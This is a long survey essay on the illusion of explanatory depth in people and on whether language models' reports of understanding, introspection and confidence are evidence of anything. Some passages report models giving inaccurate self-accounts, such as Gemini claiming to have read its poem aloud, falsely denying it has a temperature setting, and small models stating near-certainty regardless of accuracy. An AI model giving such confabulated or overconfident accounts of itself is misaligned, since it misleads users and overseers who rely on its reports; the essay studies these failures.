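Rozenblit and Keil first taught people to use a scale from 1 to 7 by showing them what someone with a shallow, partial or thorough understanding of a crossbow could say about how it works. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes, people then rated their understanding of 48 items, such as a can opener and a zip. They explained four of these in writing, showing how each step caused the next. Then they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding again along the way.

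| When people rated themselves | What they rated | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Their understanding | Near the middle of the scale |
| After writing an explanation | Their understanding | Lower |
| After the question about the mechanism | Their understanding | Lower again |
| After reading the expert's explanation | How well they had understood before reading it | Lower again |
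| Straight afterwards | How well they understood now | Higher |

Most people at first rated their understanding of zips and toilets as only reasonable, according to the figure the psychologist Steven Sloman gave in an interview with Cook, in *You Do Not Think Alone*. But they couldn't support even that rating, and Ylikoski says they were often shocked by how little they knew.

Rozenblit and Keil repeated the experiment with other kinds of knowledge. People also overrated their understanding of natural phenomena, including the tides. But their ratings did not fall when they described a procedure, such as how to cook pasta, and fell much less for film plots and for facts, such as the names of capital cities, than for devices. A general tendency to think well of oneself would not explain this pattern, because it should affect ratings for procedures and facts too.

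Children overrate how well they understand devices by second grade, so people don't need decades of using devices to become overconfident about them. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, asked children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade to rate their understanding of devices or procedures and to explain them. Second- and fourth-graders lowered their ratings after trying to explain a device, but not after describing a procedure.

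### Why zips and not capital cities?

People can usually see part of how a device works while they use it. Someone holding a zip can watch the slider bring the teeth together and work out the rest as they look. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people don't notice how much of this information is in the zip rather than in their heads. They expected people to overrate their understanding most when a device has many visible parts, like a bicycle, and less when its parts are hidden, like a computer.

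People may also confuse one level of explanation with another. A driver who knows that the brakes slow the car understands something about it, but may mistake this for an understanding of the pads, discs and fluid lines, which have parts and functions of their own.

People also find it hard to tell when an explanation is complete. Someone trying to name the capital of Australia can tell whether a name has come to mind, even if it is the wrong one. But an explanation of a zip could stop at "the slider pushes the teeth together", or go on to say why the teeth stay together when someone pulls the fabric sideways. A person silently testing their understanding can therefore stop after the first part and think they have fully explained the zip.

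Finally, people rarely have to explain how things work, so they have few past failures to learn from. By contrast, someone who cooks pasta every week has good evidence that they can do it.

Rozenblit and Keil doubted that vanity was a major reason people overrate their understanding, but later evidence suggests that it plays some part. In 2021 Gaviria and Corredor found that people overrated their understanding of inflation more than that of the stock market, and also thought it more desirable to know about inflation.

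### Drawing a bicycle

The experiments so far mainly show that people changed their minds about how well they understood things. Lawson (2006), in *The science of cycology*, tested what people actually knew. She gave them a sketch of a bicycle missing its pedals, chain and part of its frame, and asked them to draw the missing parts. They then chose the correct arrangement from sets of four pictures, so that she could identify people who knew the answer but drew badly. Before and after these tests, they rated their knowledge of how bicycles work on a scale from 1 to 7.

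| Group | At least one serious error in the drawing | At least one wrong picture | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 non-experts | 44% | 40% | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 94 non-experts, told to think about how a bicycle works | 60% | 55% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 68 cycling experts | 9% | 13% | 5.4 | 5.6 |

Lawson counted only errors that would have seriously impaired the bicycle. The most common error in the drawings was to put the chain around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. Others joined the frame to both wheels, which would make steering impossible. Almost all the people who rarely or never cycled had once learnt to ride. The second group, which was given a hint about function, did worse, probably because it included more women, who made more errors than men in all three groups. Still, the hint clearly didn't help much. Errors were less common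 when people had a real bicycle in front of them, but some people still made them.

People who rated their knowledge higher still tended to make fewer errors, with correlations of about .4 in each group. It is also hard to say how far a rating of 4.6 is too high, because the scale doesn't specify how many parts of a bicycle someone with that rating should be able to place. The other experiments have the same problem. A fall in ratings shows that people came to think less of their understanding, but only a test like Lawson's can show whether the new rating is more accurate.

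The non-experts' ratings hardly changed, although more than half of them had just drawn a bicycle that wouldn't work. One likely reason is that nobody had told them it wouldn't. People who have no idea where the chain goes notice this when they try to draw it, and one participant wrote that he or she "had no idea about its structure". But people who confidently draw the chain around both wheels may not realize they are wrong. Trying to explain something is therefore a much better way to find gaps than to find mistakes, and people who believe a complete but false explanation may be reassured by giving it.

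### Did people misunderstand the question?

A person who says they understand zips may mean that they know what a zip is for and how to use it. If they then have to explain the mechanism, they will rate their understanding lower, because they now take the question to be about the mechanism. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, tested this with 83 students, who explained a zip and a hand-operated air pump. Some first rated how well they generally understood the devices, as in the original experiment. The others rated how deeply they understood the devices' physical and mechanical workings. After the explanations, the second group's ratings fell less than the first group's for the zip and did not fall at all for the pump.

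Everyday English makes it easy to confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker. They want to know which button to press, not how radio waves work.

This explains a good part of the fall, but I doubt it shows that people don't overrate themselves. The students had learnt to use the scale from the same examples as Rozenblit and Keil's participants, including explanations, at different depths, of how a device works. Many apparently then judged whether they could use the zip, and didn't notice that they had switched to an easier question. People can make the same mistake outside a laboratory, for example when they decide they understand their boiler well enough to repair it.

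Silk-Eglit and Kurtz also considered whether people know more than they manage to write. They asked some students to compare each device with similar ones before explaining it, hoping to bring out knowledge of how the parts fit together. The explanations stayed shallow, and these students' ratings fell further than those of students who had only described what the device looked like.

### A discovery about zips or a loss of confidence?

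If people lower their rating of how well they understand zips because they discover a gap in what they know about them, they should have no reason to lower their rating for snow. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, asked people to rate their understanding of six things, explain one, and then rate all six again. In the first two experiments, all six were devices. The third used two devices, two natural phenomena and two economic questions, such as how trade with China affects the average American. The second and third experiments also included a group who typed out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The table shows how far the average ratings fell on a scale from 1 to 7.

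| Experiment | The thing people explained | The five things they didn't explain | All six things, after copying a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (240 people) | 0.39 | 0.54 | No such group |
| Second (327 people) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Third (264 people) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Trying to explain one thing also made people less sure that they understood other things. For example, people became less sure that they understood helicopters after explaining a zip, and less sure about snow after explaining a speedometer. The pattern varied from item to item, so Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that explaining something else lowers confidence more than explaining the thing itself.

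Some of the fall in people's ratings of their own understanding had nothing to do with explaining. In the second experiment, people who only copied a text also lowered their ratings, by about half as much as people who explained something. People tend to give higher ratings the first time they answer a question about themselves than when they answer it again. In the third experiment, ratings of the thing people had explained fell by only 0.06 more than ratings in the copying group. Many earlier experiments had no comparable group, so their results may overstate the effect of explaining.

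Regression to the mean is a less convincing alternative explanation. If people's first ratings were just imprecise, very high ratings would tend to fall and very low ones to rise, but the average should stay about the same.

The first two experiments also support Silk-Eglit and Kurtz. Both used the same six devices, but people in the second were told from the start to rate their ability to state how each step causes the next. Their ratings started at about 3.5, where ratings in the first experiment ended up after people gave explanations. The participants were different, so the comparison is only rough, but clarifying the question seems able to lower ratings about as much as making people answer it. Ratings in the second experiment then fell further, so the wording can't explain everything.

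Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, objects that Meyers and colleagues had people give all their second ratings on one page, which may have encouraged them to compare the items. But when she had people explain six of twelve devices, she too found that their ratings of the unexplained devices fell, and by even more than their ratings of the explained ones. An earlier dissertation had found a smaller fall for unexplained things. In a second experiment, Wilson tested people again a week later. Their ratings were still somewhat lower than at first, even for devices they hadn't seen before, and fell again when they tried to explain the devices.

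Someone who felt sure they understood zips and turned out to be wrong has learnt that this feeling overstates their understanding, so it makes sense to lower their other ratings too. Similarly, someone whose kitchen scales add 100 grams to a bag of flour should not trust them with sugar. Meyers and colleagues had earlier found that people who failed to explain something, even how a helicopter takes off, were more willing to adopt the view of professional economists than that of the general public. Their doubts made them more willing to defer to people who knew more, not to just anyone.

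This kind of doubt can improve people's calibration but not their resolution, because lowering every rating by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. In the first experiment, people lowered their ratings just as much for devices unlike the one they had explained as for similar ones, which suggests that they were not working out what else they had missed.

People also seem to learn something specific about what they explain. In a study by Wilson and Marsh, people rated how complete and accurate their explanations were. The less complete they thought an explanation was, the more they lowered their rating of how well they understood that device. The number of causal links they had written down also helped predict how far the rating fell. But in Wilson's later experiment, the quality of the explanations had no detectable effect on how far people lowered their ratings of the other devices.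 Explaining a device therefore probably shows people gaps in that explanation and also makes them more cautious about the other devices.

*A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Waterloo, also complicates the original comparison between kinds of knowledge. It reports that people overrated how well they could describe familiar film plots but again judged their knowledge of common procedures accurately. The illusion may therefore be less specific to causal knowledge than Rozenblit and Keil thought, and people can overrate their ability to give any account they have never had to give in full.

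### Explaining a policy

If people support policies partly because they think they understand them, trying to explain the policies might make them less certain. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach and colleagues (2013) asked Americans to explain step by step how policies such as a national flat tax would work. People then rated their understanding lower and expressed more moderate opinions. Listing reasons for supporting or opposing a policy had neither effect. In another experiment, people who had explained a policy were less likely to donate to a group that campaigned on it.

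The method attracted interest as a way to reduce political hostility, but its effect on opinions has not replicated well. In 2021 Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio reported two close replications of the experiment that compared explanations with reasons, and one of the experiment on donations. Each had more than 300 participants. Explaining a policy again lowered people's ratings of their understanding, but their opinions stayed as extreme as before.

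The two findings are compatible, because people can hold an opinion about a policy without knowing how it works. Someone may discover that they can't explain how a flat tax would affect government revenue and still think it unfair for a cleaner and a banker to pay the same rate. Others may trust a party or an economist to have worked out the details. Fernbach and colleagues were probably right that people overrate their understanding of policies, but they probably overestimated how much people's opinions depend on that understanding.

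### Borrowed knowledge

Relying on other people's knowledge is often reasonable. Nearly everyone knows that humans need oxygen, but few people can say what the body does with it. In *Folkscience*, Keil (2003) argues that people have a sparse framework of expectations about how things work and supplement it by finding someone who knows more. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) adds that scientists' explanations may have similar gaps, and that science succeeds because scientists learn to draw on what others understand.

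People can overrate their understanding when they count other people's knowledge as their own. In 2016 Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb had people read about made-up discoveries, such as a rock that glows without any source of light. People rated their understanding of the rock higher if they read that scientists had explained it than if they read that scientists had not, though in neither case did they learn how it worked. Their ratings did not rise when they read that scientists were keeping the explanation secret. So people seem to have given themselves credit for knowledge they could get from others.

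Easy access to knowledge through search engines may lead people to overrate their own understanding. In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil asked one group of people to look up explanations online, such as how a zip works, while another group answered without help. Both groups then rated how well they could explain unrelated things, such as why there are more Atlantic hurricanes in August. The people who had used the internet gave higher ratings, although their searches had taught them nothing about those topics.

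The group that had searched the internet was more confident even when the researchers gave the second group the same text that the first had found online. Nobody had to struggle in that version, so the difference doesn't seem to depend on struggling without the internet, which the findings of Meyers and colleagues suggest could lower confidence. People who searched and found nothing useful were also more confident. To check that people weren't counting what they could look up as their own knowledge, Fisher and colleagues had them choose a brain scan to represent their own brain while it answered such questions. Those who had searched chose scans showing more activity. These experiments measured how much people thought they knew, not whether they could explain the hurricanes.

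*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, predicts that such illusions will grow as AI systems make explanations easier to get, because people may mistake shallow explanations for deep ones. This is plausible, since a chatbot can produce fluent prose that feels clear on almost any topic, but the evidence so far is mixed.

A 2025 study by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues compared how much pupils thought they had learnt with how well they did in an exam. Almost a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those who could use an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems than those who had only their books and notes. They then scored 17 per cent lower than that group in an exam taken without the chatbot, yet they did not think they had learnt less. Another group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints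 without giving away the answer. They did about as well in the exam as pupils with no chatbot, but thought they had done better.

People can also misjudge how well they do while they still have the chatbot. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues (2026) had 246 people use ChatGPT to answer 20 logic questions from the American law-school admission test. They scored about 3 points higher than people who took the test without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. These results don't show whether the participants understood the answers, because they could have estimated how often the chatbot was right without following its reasoning.

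Learning from a chatbot doesn't always make people feel that they understand more. In 2025 Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun reported seven experiments with more than 10,000 people. Some participants learnt about a subject, such as planting a vegetable garden, from an AI summary, and others from ordinary web links. Those who read the summaries said they had gained shallower knowledge, and they were roughly right, because the advice they then wrote for someone else was shorter and less original. They may have noticed how little they had done to find the information and put it together. The Turkish pupils also did less of the work themselves, but they had just seen one correct answer after another, which they may have mistaken for their own progress.

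## What would a system's report that it understands be evidence of?

People who learn from a chatbot can misjudge how much they have understood, and they may also wonder whether the chatbot understands its own answers. Chatbots run on language models, AI systems that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to answer questions. If someone explains the tides to a chatbot and asks whether it has understood, it will probably say yes. How strongly that answer supports the conclusion that it has understood depends on what would lead a system to say yes. Philosophers began arguing about a similar report, a denial of understanding, decades before such chatbots existed.

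### The man in the room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but people can tell that he didn't, and Schank's programs could draw similar conclusions. Some researchers claimed that such programs literally understood the stories.

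To test this claim, the philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined doing a program's work himself. He sits in a locked room with a large stock of Chinese writing and English rules for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules and passes others back. Without knowing it, he is answering questions about a story. They also ask him questions about English stories, which he answers in the usual way. Both sets of answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he finds it obvious that he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese. He concludes that a computer running the program understands nothing either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

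Searle meant this thought experiment, known as the Chinese room, to show that running a program is never enough for understanding. His critics have disputed almost every step. In one step, Searle infers what the system understands from what the man reports about himself. Everything an observer can see suggests understanding, but Searle lets a first-person report override it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* quotes his maxim "always insist on the first-person point of view". Daniel Dennett and others thought this leaned towards dualism, the view that the mind is something separate from the physical world. Searle denied that it did. But even someone who shares his respect for first-person reports can ask whether this one is about the man or the whole system.

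According to the systems reply, the man's report covers only the man. He is one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the paper he works on, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. The philosopher Ned Block compares Searle's inference to concluding that Bill's company has never sold uranium to North Korea because Bill hasn't, which plainly doesn't follow (quoted in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Block's Reply*).

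Searle found it absurd that a man might not understand Chinese while the man together with some bits of paper did. He also gave a more precise answer, in which the man memorises the rules and symbols, does all the work in his head, and can leave the room and converse outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't know which symbol means "hamburger". Searle argued that nothing therefore remains that could understand Chinese.

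The memorised system may still understand things that the man has no access to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives Jack Copeland's example of catching a cricket ball, in which parts of the brain solve difficult equations that few of the people who catch the ball could solve. Block imagines that the man runs the program as a job, from nine to five. While working, he responds to everything as the program dictates. If someone speaks to him in English, he may answer with a badly pronounced "No speak English", because the program describes a Chinese speaker who once memorised that phrase. At five he stops, and reacts to Chinese as any other English speaker would. Block thinks that two intelligent systems share the man's body, and that the man is aware of the thoughts of only one.

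David Cole suggests asking the Chinese room more personal questions, like "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The Chinese answers would not give the man's height or his breakfast, so if anyone understands these questions, it isn't him. The blogger Zinbiel, in *Searle's Inside Man*, adds a second slot to the room, for English. If someone uses it to ask the man whether he knows what the Chinese conversation was about, he consults his own brain and writes that he doesn't. If someone asks the same question in Chinese, he follows the rules and produces an answer that means "Of course I know". The two reports are compatible because different processes produced them.

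Searle anticipated the idea of two systems in one man. He replied that the English system knows that the stories are about hamburgers, while the Chinese system knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But that is how the symbols look to the man, so the reply assumes what his critics deny. His stronger objection was that their only reason to think the system understood was its good answers, and whether good answers are enough was the point at issue. The idea of two systems removes a piece of evidence against the system's understanding without supplying any in favour. The system's report "Of course I know" doesn't supply any either, since the program would produce whatever a Chinese speaker would be likely to write.

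If understanding is an ability to explain, infer, apply and carry on correctly, good answers are stronger evidence of it than Searle allowed. A system that can infer that nobody ate the burned hamburger understands some of the story but not all of it, because it couldn't pick out a hamburger on a plate. Searle thought understanding also requires that the symbols mean something to whoever uses them, and he later linked this closely to consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who reject the link can hold that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness.

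### How far a report changes the odds

A report supports understanding only as far as it is likelier from a system that understands than from one that doesn't. The same rule applied to the feeling of understanding. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely, before asking, that a system does or doesn't understand the tides. Let a be the chance that it reports "I understand" if it does, and b the chance that it reports this if it doesn't. After the report, the probability that it understands is

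a / (a + b)

After a denial, the probability is (1 − a) / ((1 − a) + (1 − b)). The table works out two cases.

| Chance of "I understand" if it understands | Chance of "I understand" if it doesn't | Probability that it understands, after "I understand" | After a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |

In the top row, the report raises the probability that the system understands by about one percentage point, even though nearly every system that understands would give it. In the bottom row, a system that understands is slightly less likely to give the report, but the report is much better evidence because systems that don't understand seldom give it.

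A denial is more informative than a claim in both rows, but training can remove that difference too. A model trained to deny that it understands anything may do so 99 per cent of the time whether or not it understands, and its denial then doesn't change the probability that it understands. Asking repeatedly doesn't help much. Twenty independent reports like the one in the top row would raise the probability to 75 per cent, but twenty answers from the same model are not independent, because if training has made "yes" its usual answer, it will keep giving that answer.

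Language models are probably closer to the top row, because they learn from text that includes many replies to questions like "Do you see what I mean?" A model can learn which reply usually comes next whether or not it has understood anything. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, point out that the training text contains many introspective reports by people. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls such text a "playbook" for acting like an introspective agent, which models can follow whether or not they are one.

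Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's model Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model described six steps, including picturing a family of elephants on the savanna and revising the poem. It also claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. One could charitably match some of the other steps to real events in the model. For example, the rhymes it chose at the start did influence the later ones. But most plausibly, the model was imitating what human writers say about their work.

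Denials can be just as misleading. The two researchers asked an earlier model, Gemini Pro 1.0, to estimate its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. It usually answered that it had no such setting, which was false, and some of its answers confused the setting with body temperature. A model can also learn to repeat the many confident statements people have written that computers understand nothing.

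Children also learn to say "I understand" by imitation, but other people correct them when they turn out to be wrong, so imitation alone isn't the problem. Developers could train a model similarly by penalising claims to understand that its later answers didn't support, which could bring it closer to the bottom row. Without such training, there is little reason to expect the model's report to change if the understanding is missing.

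### The argument from the human case

A language model might give a poor description of what goes on inside it when it works out why there are two high tides a day. People have the same difficulty. They can't describe how they recalled their mother's maiden name, or state the rule by which they know that "Joe jumped until the bell rang" means he jumped repeatedly. If people can understand a sentence without seeing how they do it, a model's inability to describe its workings isn't evidence that it doesn't understand.

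For the same reason, a fluent description doesn't make a system's report better evidence. People who didn't notice that they had been given the wrong photograph readily explained why they had chosen it, and the split-brain patient answered at once when researchers asked about the shovel. Lindsey mentions that language models can also misdescribe how they do a calculation. To know whether such a description is accurate, we would have to examine the mechanism, and even an accurate description might come from a textbook about language models.

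This argument applies only to descriptions of a system's inner workings. Being able to explain the tides, by contrast, is part of understanding them. A model that can't explain the bulge on the far side of the Earth, or whose explanation fails on a new question, has a gap in its understanding, just as the reader of the chapter did. The argument also doesn't show that any machine understands, only that machines shouldn't have to meet a requirement that people couldn't meet themselves.

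Human reports arguably deserve more trust, even if people can't see how they understand. Anyone who says "I understand" has much the same kind of brain as the listener, who knows from experience that the words tend to go with being able to continue. Searle makes a similar point about animals. People attribute minds to dogs and apes partly because they can't otherwise make sense of the animals' behaviour, and partly because they see that the animals "are made of similar stuff to ourselves". He accepts that people would find it irresistible to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person. But he thinks they should stop once they could explain its behaviour in some other way, especially if they knew it was running a formal program.

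People's claims to understand something also have a long track record. Parents, teachers and colleagues constantly compare such claims with what people can do, so they have some idea when to discount one. Psychologists have added to this record, for example by finding that people overrate their understanding of how zips work. A new language model has no such record, and an older model's record may not apply to it if developers trained the two differently.

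This objection is a good reason to give more weight to a person's report than to a machine's when nobody has checked either. Shared biology lets people use what they know about some humans to judge others. The objection matters less once a system has its own record, because people can compare thousands of its claims with its answers to see how often each kind of claim is correct.

Searle's point about explaining behaviour is less convincing. If neuroscientists could explain all of a person's answers by the activity of neurons, nobody would conclude that the person had never understood those answers. Searle would reply that neurons can produce understanding and a formal program can't. But his evidence about programs depends heavily on the man's report, which is only about the man's own understanding.

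### When a report counts as introspective

A system's reports can be mostly accurate without being introspective. Lindsey sets four conditions that a model's description of its internal state must meet to demonstrate introspective awareness. Two of them are that the description is accurate and that it depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the usual design for language models, only because its developers trained it to do so, without inspecting its own design.

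The influence must also run inside the model, not through the text it has already produced. If researchers make a model keep returning to one subject, it may identify this pattern after writing a few sentences, but anyone who read those sentences could do the same.

Lastly, the model must represent the state as its own before describing it. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to produce the word "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. The answer may begin "I am thinking about" because such answers usually do, and continue with "love" because of the stimulation. This answer is accurate and has the right kind of internal cause, but the model need not have represented anything about itself. Asking whether the model notices any unexpected thoughts is more revealing, because a tendency to say "love" does not by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey asked such questions after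 adding concepts to models' internal activity, but accepts that the results are only indirect evidence that models represent their own states.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) notes that researchers often treat privileged access as a requirement for introspection. Under the definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025), a system introspects if it gets information about its internal states by a more reliable process than any that an outsider without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with an observer, except that it limits how much computation the observer may use. Without that limit, an outsider who could measure everything inside a model might always match it, and no model could count as introspecting.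 Oddly, though, if researchers found an equally reliable way to read some internal state with no more computation, a model that had been introspecting on that state would stop doing so without having changed.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, use a stricter definition that doesn't mention how much computation is used. The model must be able to access the information because its internal states encode it, and an outsider who sees only the text going in and out must be unable to recover it reliably. They tested whether models could use such access to control their own activity. A model had to repeat one sentence for 50 turns, and after each turn it received a score based on its internal activity, such as how closely the activity resembled that for positive sentences. Because the sentence was fixed, the model could raise its score only by changing its activity.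 Some of the effects were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent across the four models. Poor control doesn't rule out accurate reports, however, since people who can't stop worrying can usually report that they are worried.

Comșa and Shanahan require much less. They call a report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. They leave out privileged access because on some theories, such as Carruthers's, people learn about their own minds in much the same way they learn about other people's. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes the two rival definitions as "thin" and "thick".

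### A model judging its own temperature

The two definitions give different verdicts on whether a model can introspect its sampling temperature. A language model gives each possible next word (or piece of a word) a probability, and the system then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature adjusts them before the pick. If p and q are the probabilities of two words at a temperature of 1, the odds between them at temperature T are

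(p / q)^(1/T)

Suppose only two words are possible, with probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, or odds of four to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds become sixteen to one, and the more likely word has a 94 per cent chance. At a temperature of 2, the odds fall to two to one, and its chance falls to 67 per cent. Text therefore becomes less predictable and stranger as the temperature rises.

Comșa and Shanahan set the temperature of Gemini Pro 1.0 to 0.5 or 1.5, then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At the low setting, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and judged the temperature to be low because the sentence was simple and factual. At the high setting, it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding across flood plains for love, and judged the temperature to be high. The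 model wasn't always right, and the researchers offered these examples as illustrations without measuring its accuracy. They count the correct answers as minimal introspection because the temperature influenced the sentence, and the model used the sentence to reach its answer.

Song and colleagues compare this with a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that an experimenter has just used on them, and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report, but reading a thermometer is not introspection. Similarly, anyone could read the sentence about elephants and guess the model's sampling temperature.

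They then tested four newer models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, at temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). Whatever the temperature, the models nearly always judged it high if they had written a crazy sentence and low if they had written a factual one. So they were apparently judging the temperature by the style of the sentence, which depended mostly on the request.

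In a second study, the models also judged the temperature behind sentences that they had just written or that other models had written, given only the request and the sentence. They did no better than chance in either case. Because their reports weren't reliably accurate, this result also counts against the thin definition's claim. But two-thirds of the requests were for factual or crazy sentences, which may have hidden any trace of the temperature, so the results don't show that models would do equally badly with ordinary sentences.

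Temperature is also a poor test case for privileged access because it changes the probabilities after the model has calculated them. It affects the model only through the words the system picks, which anyone can read. A model's failure to sense its temperature is weak evidence about whether it can sense states that are part of its calculations, such as how close it came to giving a different answer. Across a wider range of tasks, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that models can have it on certain tasks under favourable conditions, but not universally or reliably.

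### Introspection without understanding, and the reverse

Even a model that could sense its own temperature might understand nothing about elephants. The man in the Chinese room can introspect. He knows he is looking at squiggles, following a rule and perhaps getting bored, but he doesn't understand the conversation. A language model might likewise detect and correctly report that it is unsure why there are two high tides a day, and be unsure because it doesn't understand the tides.

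A system could also understand without introspecting. It might answer every new question about the tides, including what would happen if the Moon were farther away, without representing any of its own states. But a system's failure to report its states wouldn't show that it lacked introspection. Lindsey points out that people who can't speak or write can presumably still introspect, and that some animals may too.

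Understanding, unlike a passing thought, is a lasting ability, so reports of it raise a further difficulty. A model might have an internal state that usually accompanies this ability, as relief accompanied B's discovery of how to continue the series. Its report of that state could meet all of Lindsey's conditions. But if the state sometimes occurred without the ability, the model could describe the state correctly and still wrongly conclude that it understood the tides.

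## Do language models' reports about themselves match what they can do?

After explaining the tides, a language model may say that it is sure of its answer or that it understands gravity. It may also describe how it worked out the answer or what it is thinking now. Anyone can check the first two claims by asking the model more questions, so experiments on such claims bear directly on whether models understand what they seem to understand. To check the descriptions, researchers have to look inside the model or alter its activity. Those experiments show how much access a model has to its own workings, but not whether it understands the tides.

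### How sure a model says it is

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that their larger models were well calibrated on suitably formatted multiple-choice questions. When a model gave an option a probability of 70 per cent, for example, that option was right about 70 per cent of the time. They also trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would know the answer. The models predicted this well for the kinds of question they had trained on, but their predictions were less well calibrated for new kinds.

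The probabilities a language model computes for possible answers as it responds can differ from the confidence it states when asked how sure it is. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that fairly small models, with 3 to 9 billion adjustable numbers, claim almost complete confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right. How widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next words is a substantially better guide to whether its answer is right than its stated confidence. So these models have information about how likely they are to be wrong, but what they say reflects very little of it.

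The same paper describes research into why. One study found that a model computes its confidence while it produces the answer, stores the result, and retrieves it when someone asks. Another, by Miao and Ungar, found separate internal signals for how likely an answer is to be right and for how sure the model will say it is, and either signal could change without the other. A model could therefore have a fairly good internal estimate of whether each answer is right but still say it is certain every time.

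Larger models also have trouble with stated confidence. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 leading models how confident they were in their answers and graded them with the Brier score. If p is the stated probability of being right, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is the average of

(p − y)²

A perfect Brier score is 0. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time but always reports 100 per cent confidence scores 0.40. Someone who picks one of four options at random and always reports 25 per cent confidence scores about 0.19. So a model can be much more accurate than a guesser and still get a worse score. Several of the 15 models did worse than a calibrated guesser despite reasonable accuracy, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. But the Brier score depends on both calibration and resolution, so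 a bad score does not show which of them is at fault.

Forecasting whether it can solve a problem is harder for a model than judging an answer it has already given. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics that studies curved spaces. It was to include only conjectures it believed it had at least a 50 per cent chance of settling in one or two sessions. On 12 August 2026 it stated its chances, and over the next three weeks copies of the model tried to prove or disprove every conjecture. The researchers checked the solutions with a program called Lean, though some proofs assumed geometric facts that Lean's library doesn't yet cover. They left out eight conjectures that somebody had already settled and five with faulty wording.

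| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Settled by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 |

The model's forecasts implied that it would settle about 54 of the 87 conjectures, but it settled nine. Its Brier score was 0.35, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every conjecture a 50 per cent chance. The forecasts were better at separating the conjectures it would settle from the others than at estimating its chances. In a random pair of one settled and one unsettled conjecture, the settled one had the higher forecast about 71 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures that it rated at 75 per cent or more, and five of the other 70.

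With only nine successes, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for that 71 per cent runs from about 52 to 91. That interval is too narrow, because it treats the conjectures as independent, when one line of argument settled three of them and another settled two. The model may also have looked more overconfident than usual because it chose the conjectures itself. Anyone who picks from a long list the problems they think they can solve will pick many whose difficulty they have underestimated. But this is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 10 per cent and the model's average forecast of 62 per cent.

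Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible plan for a proof. For instance, it reduced the conjecture it rated at 90 per cent to a set of inequalities, then couldn't prove them. People make a similar mistake when they think they have explained a zip after describing what the slider does. But these failures are weak evidence about whether the model understood the conjectures, since a mathematician can understand a conjecture and never prove it. The model's ranking of the conjectures may also reflect how hard they look to anyone, rather than private information about what it can do. That would be the case if a geometer who had never used the model could have ranked them equally well.

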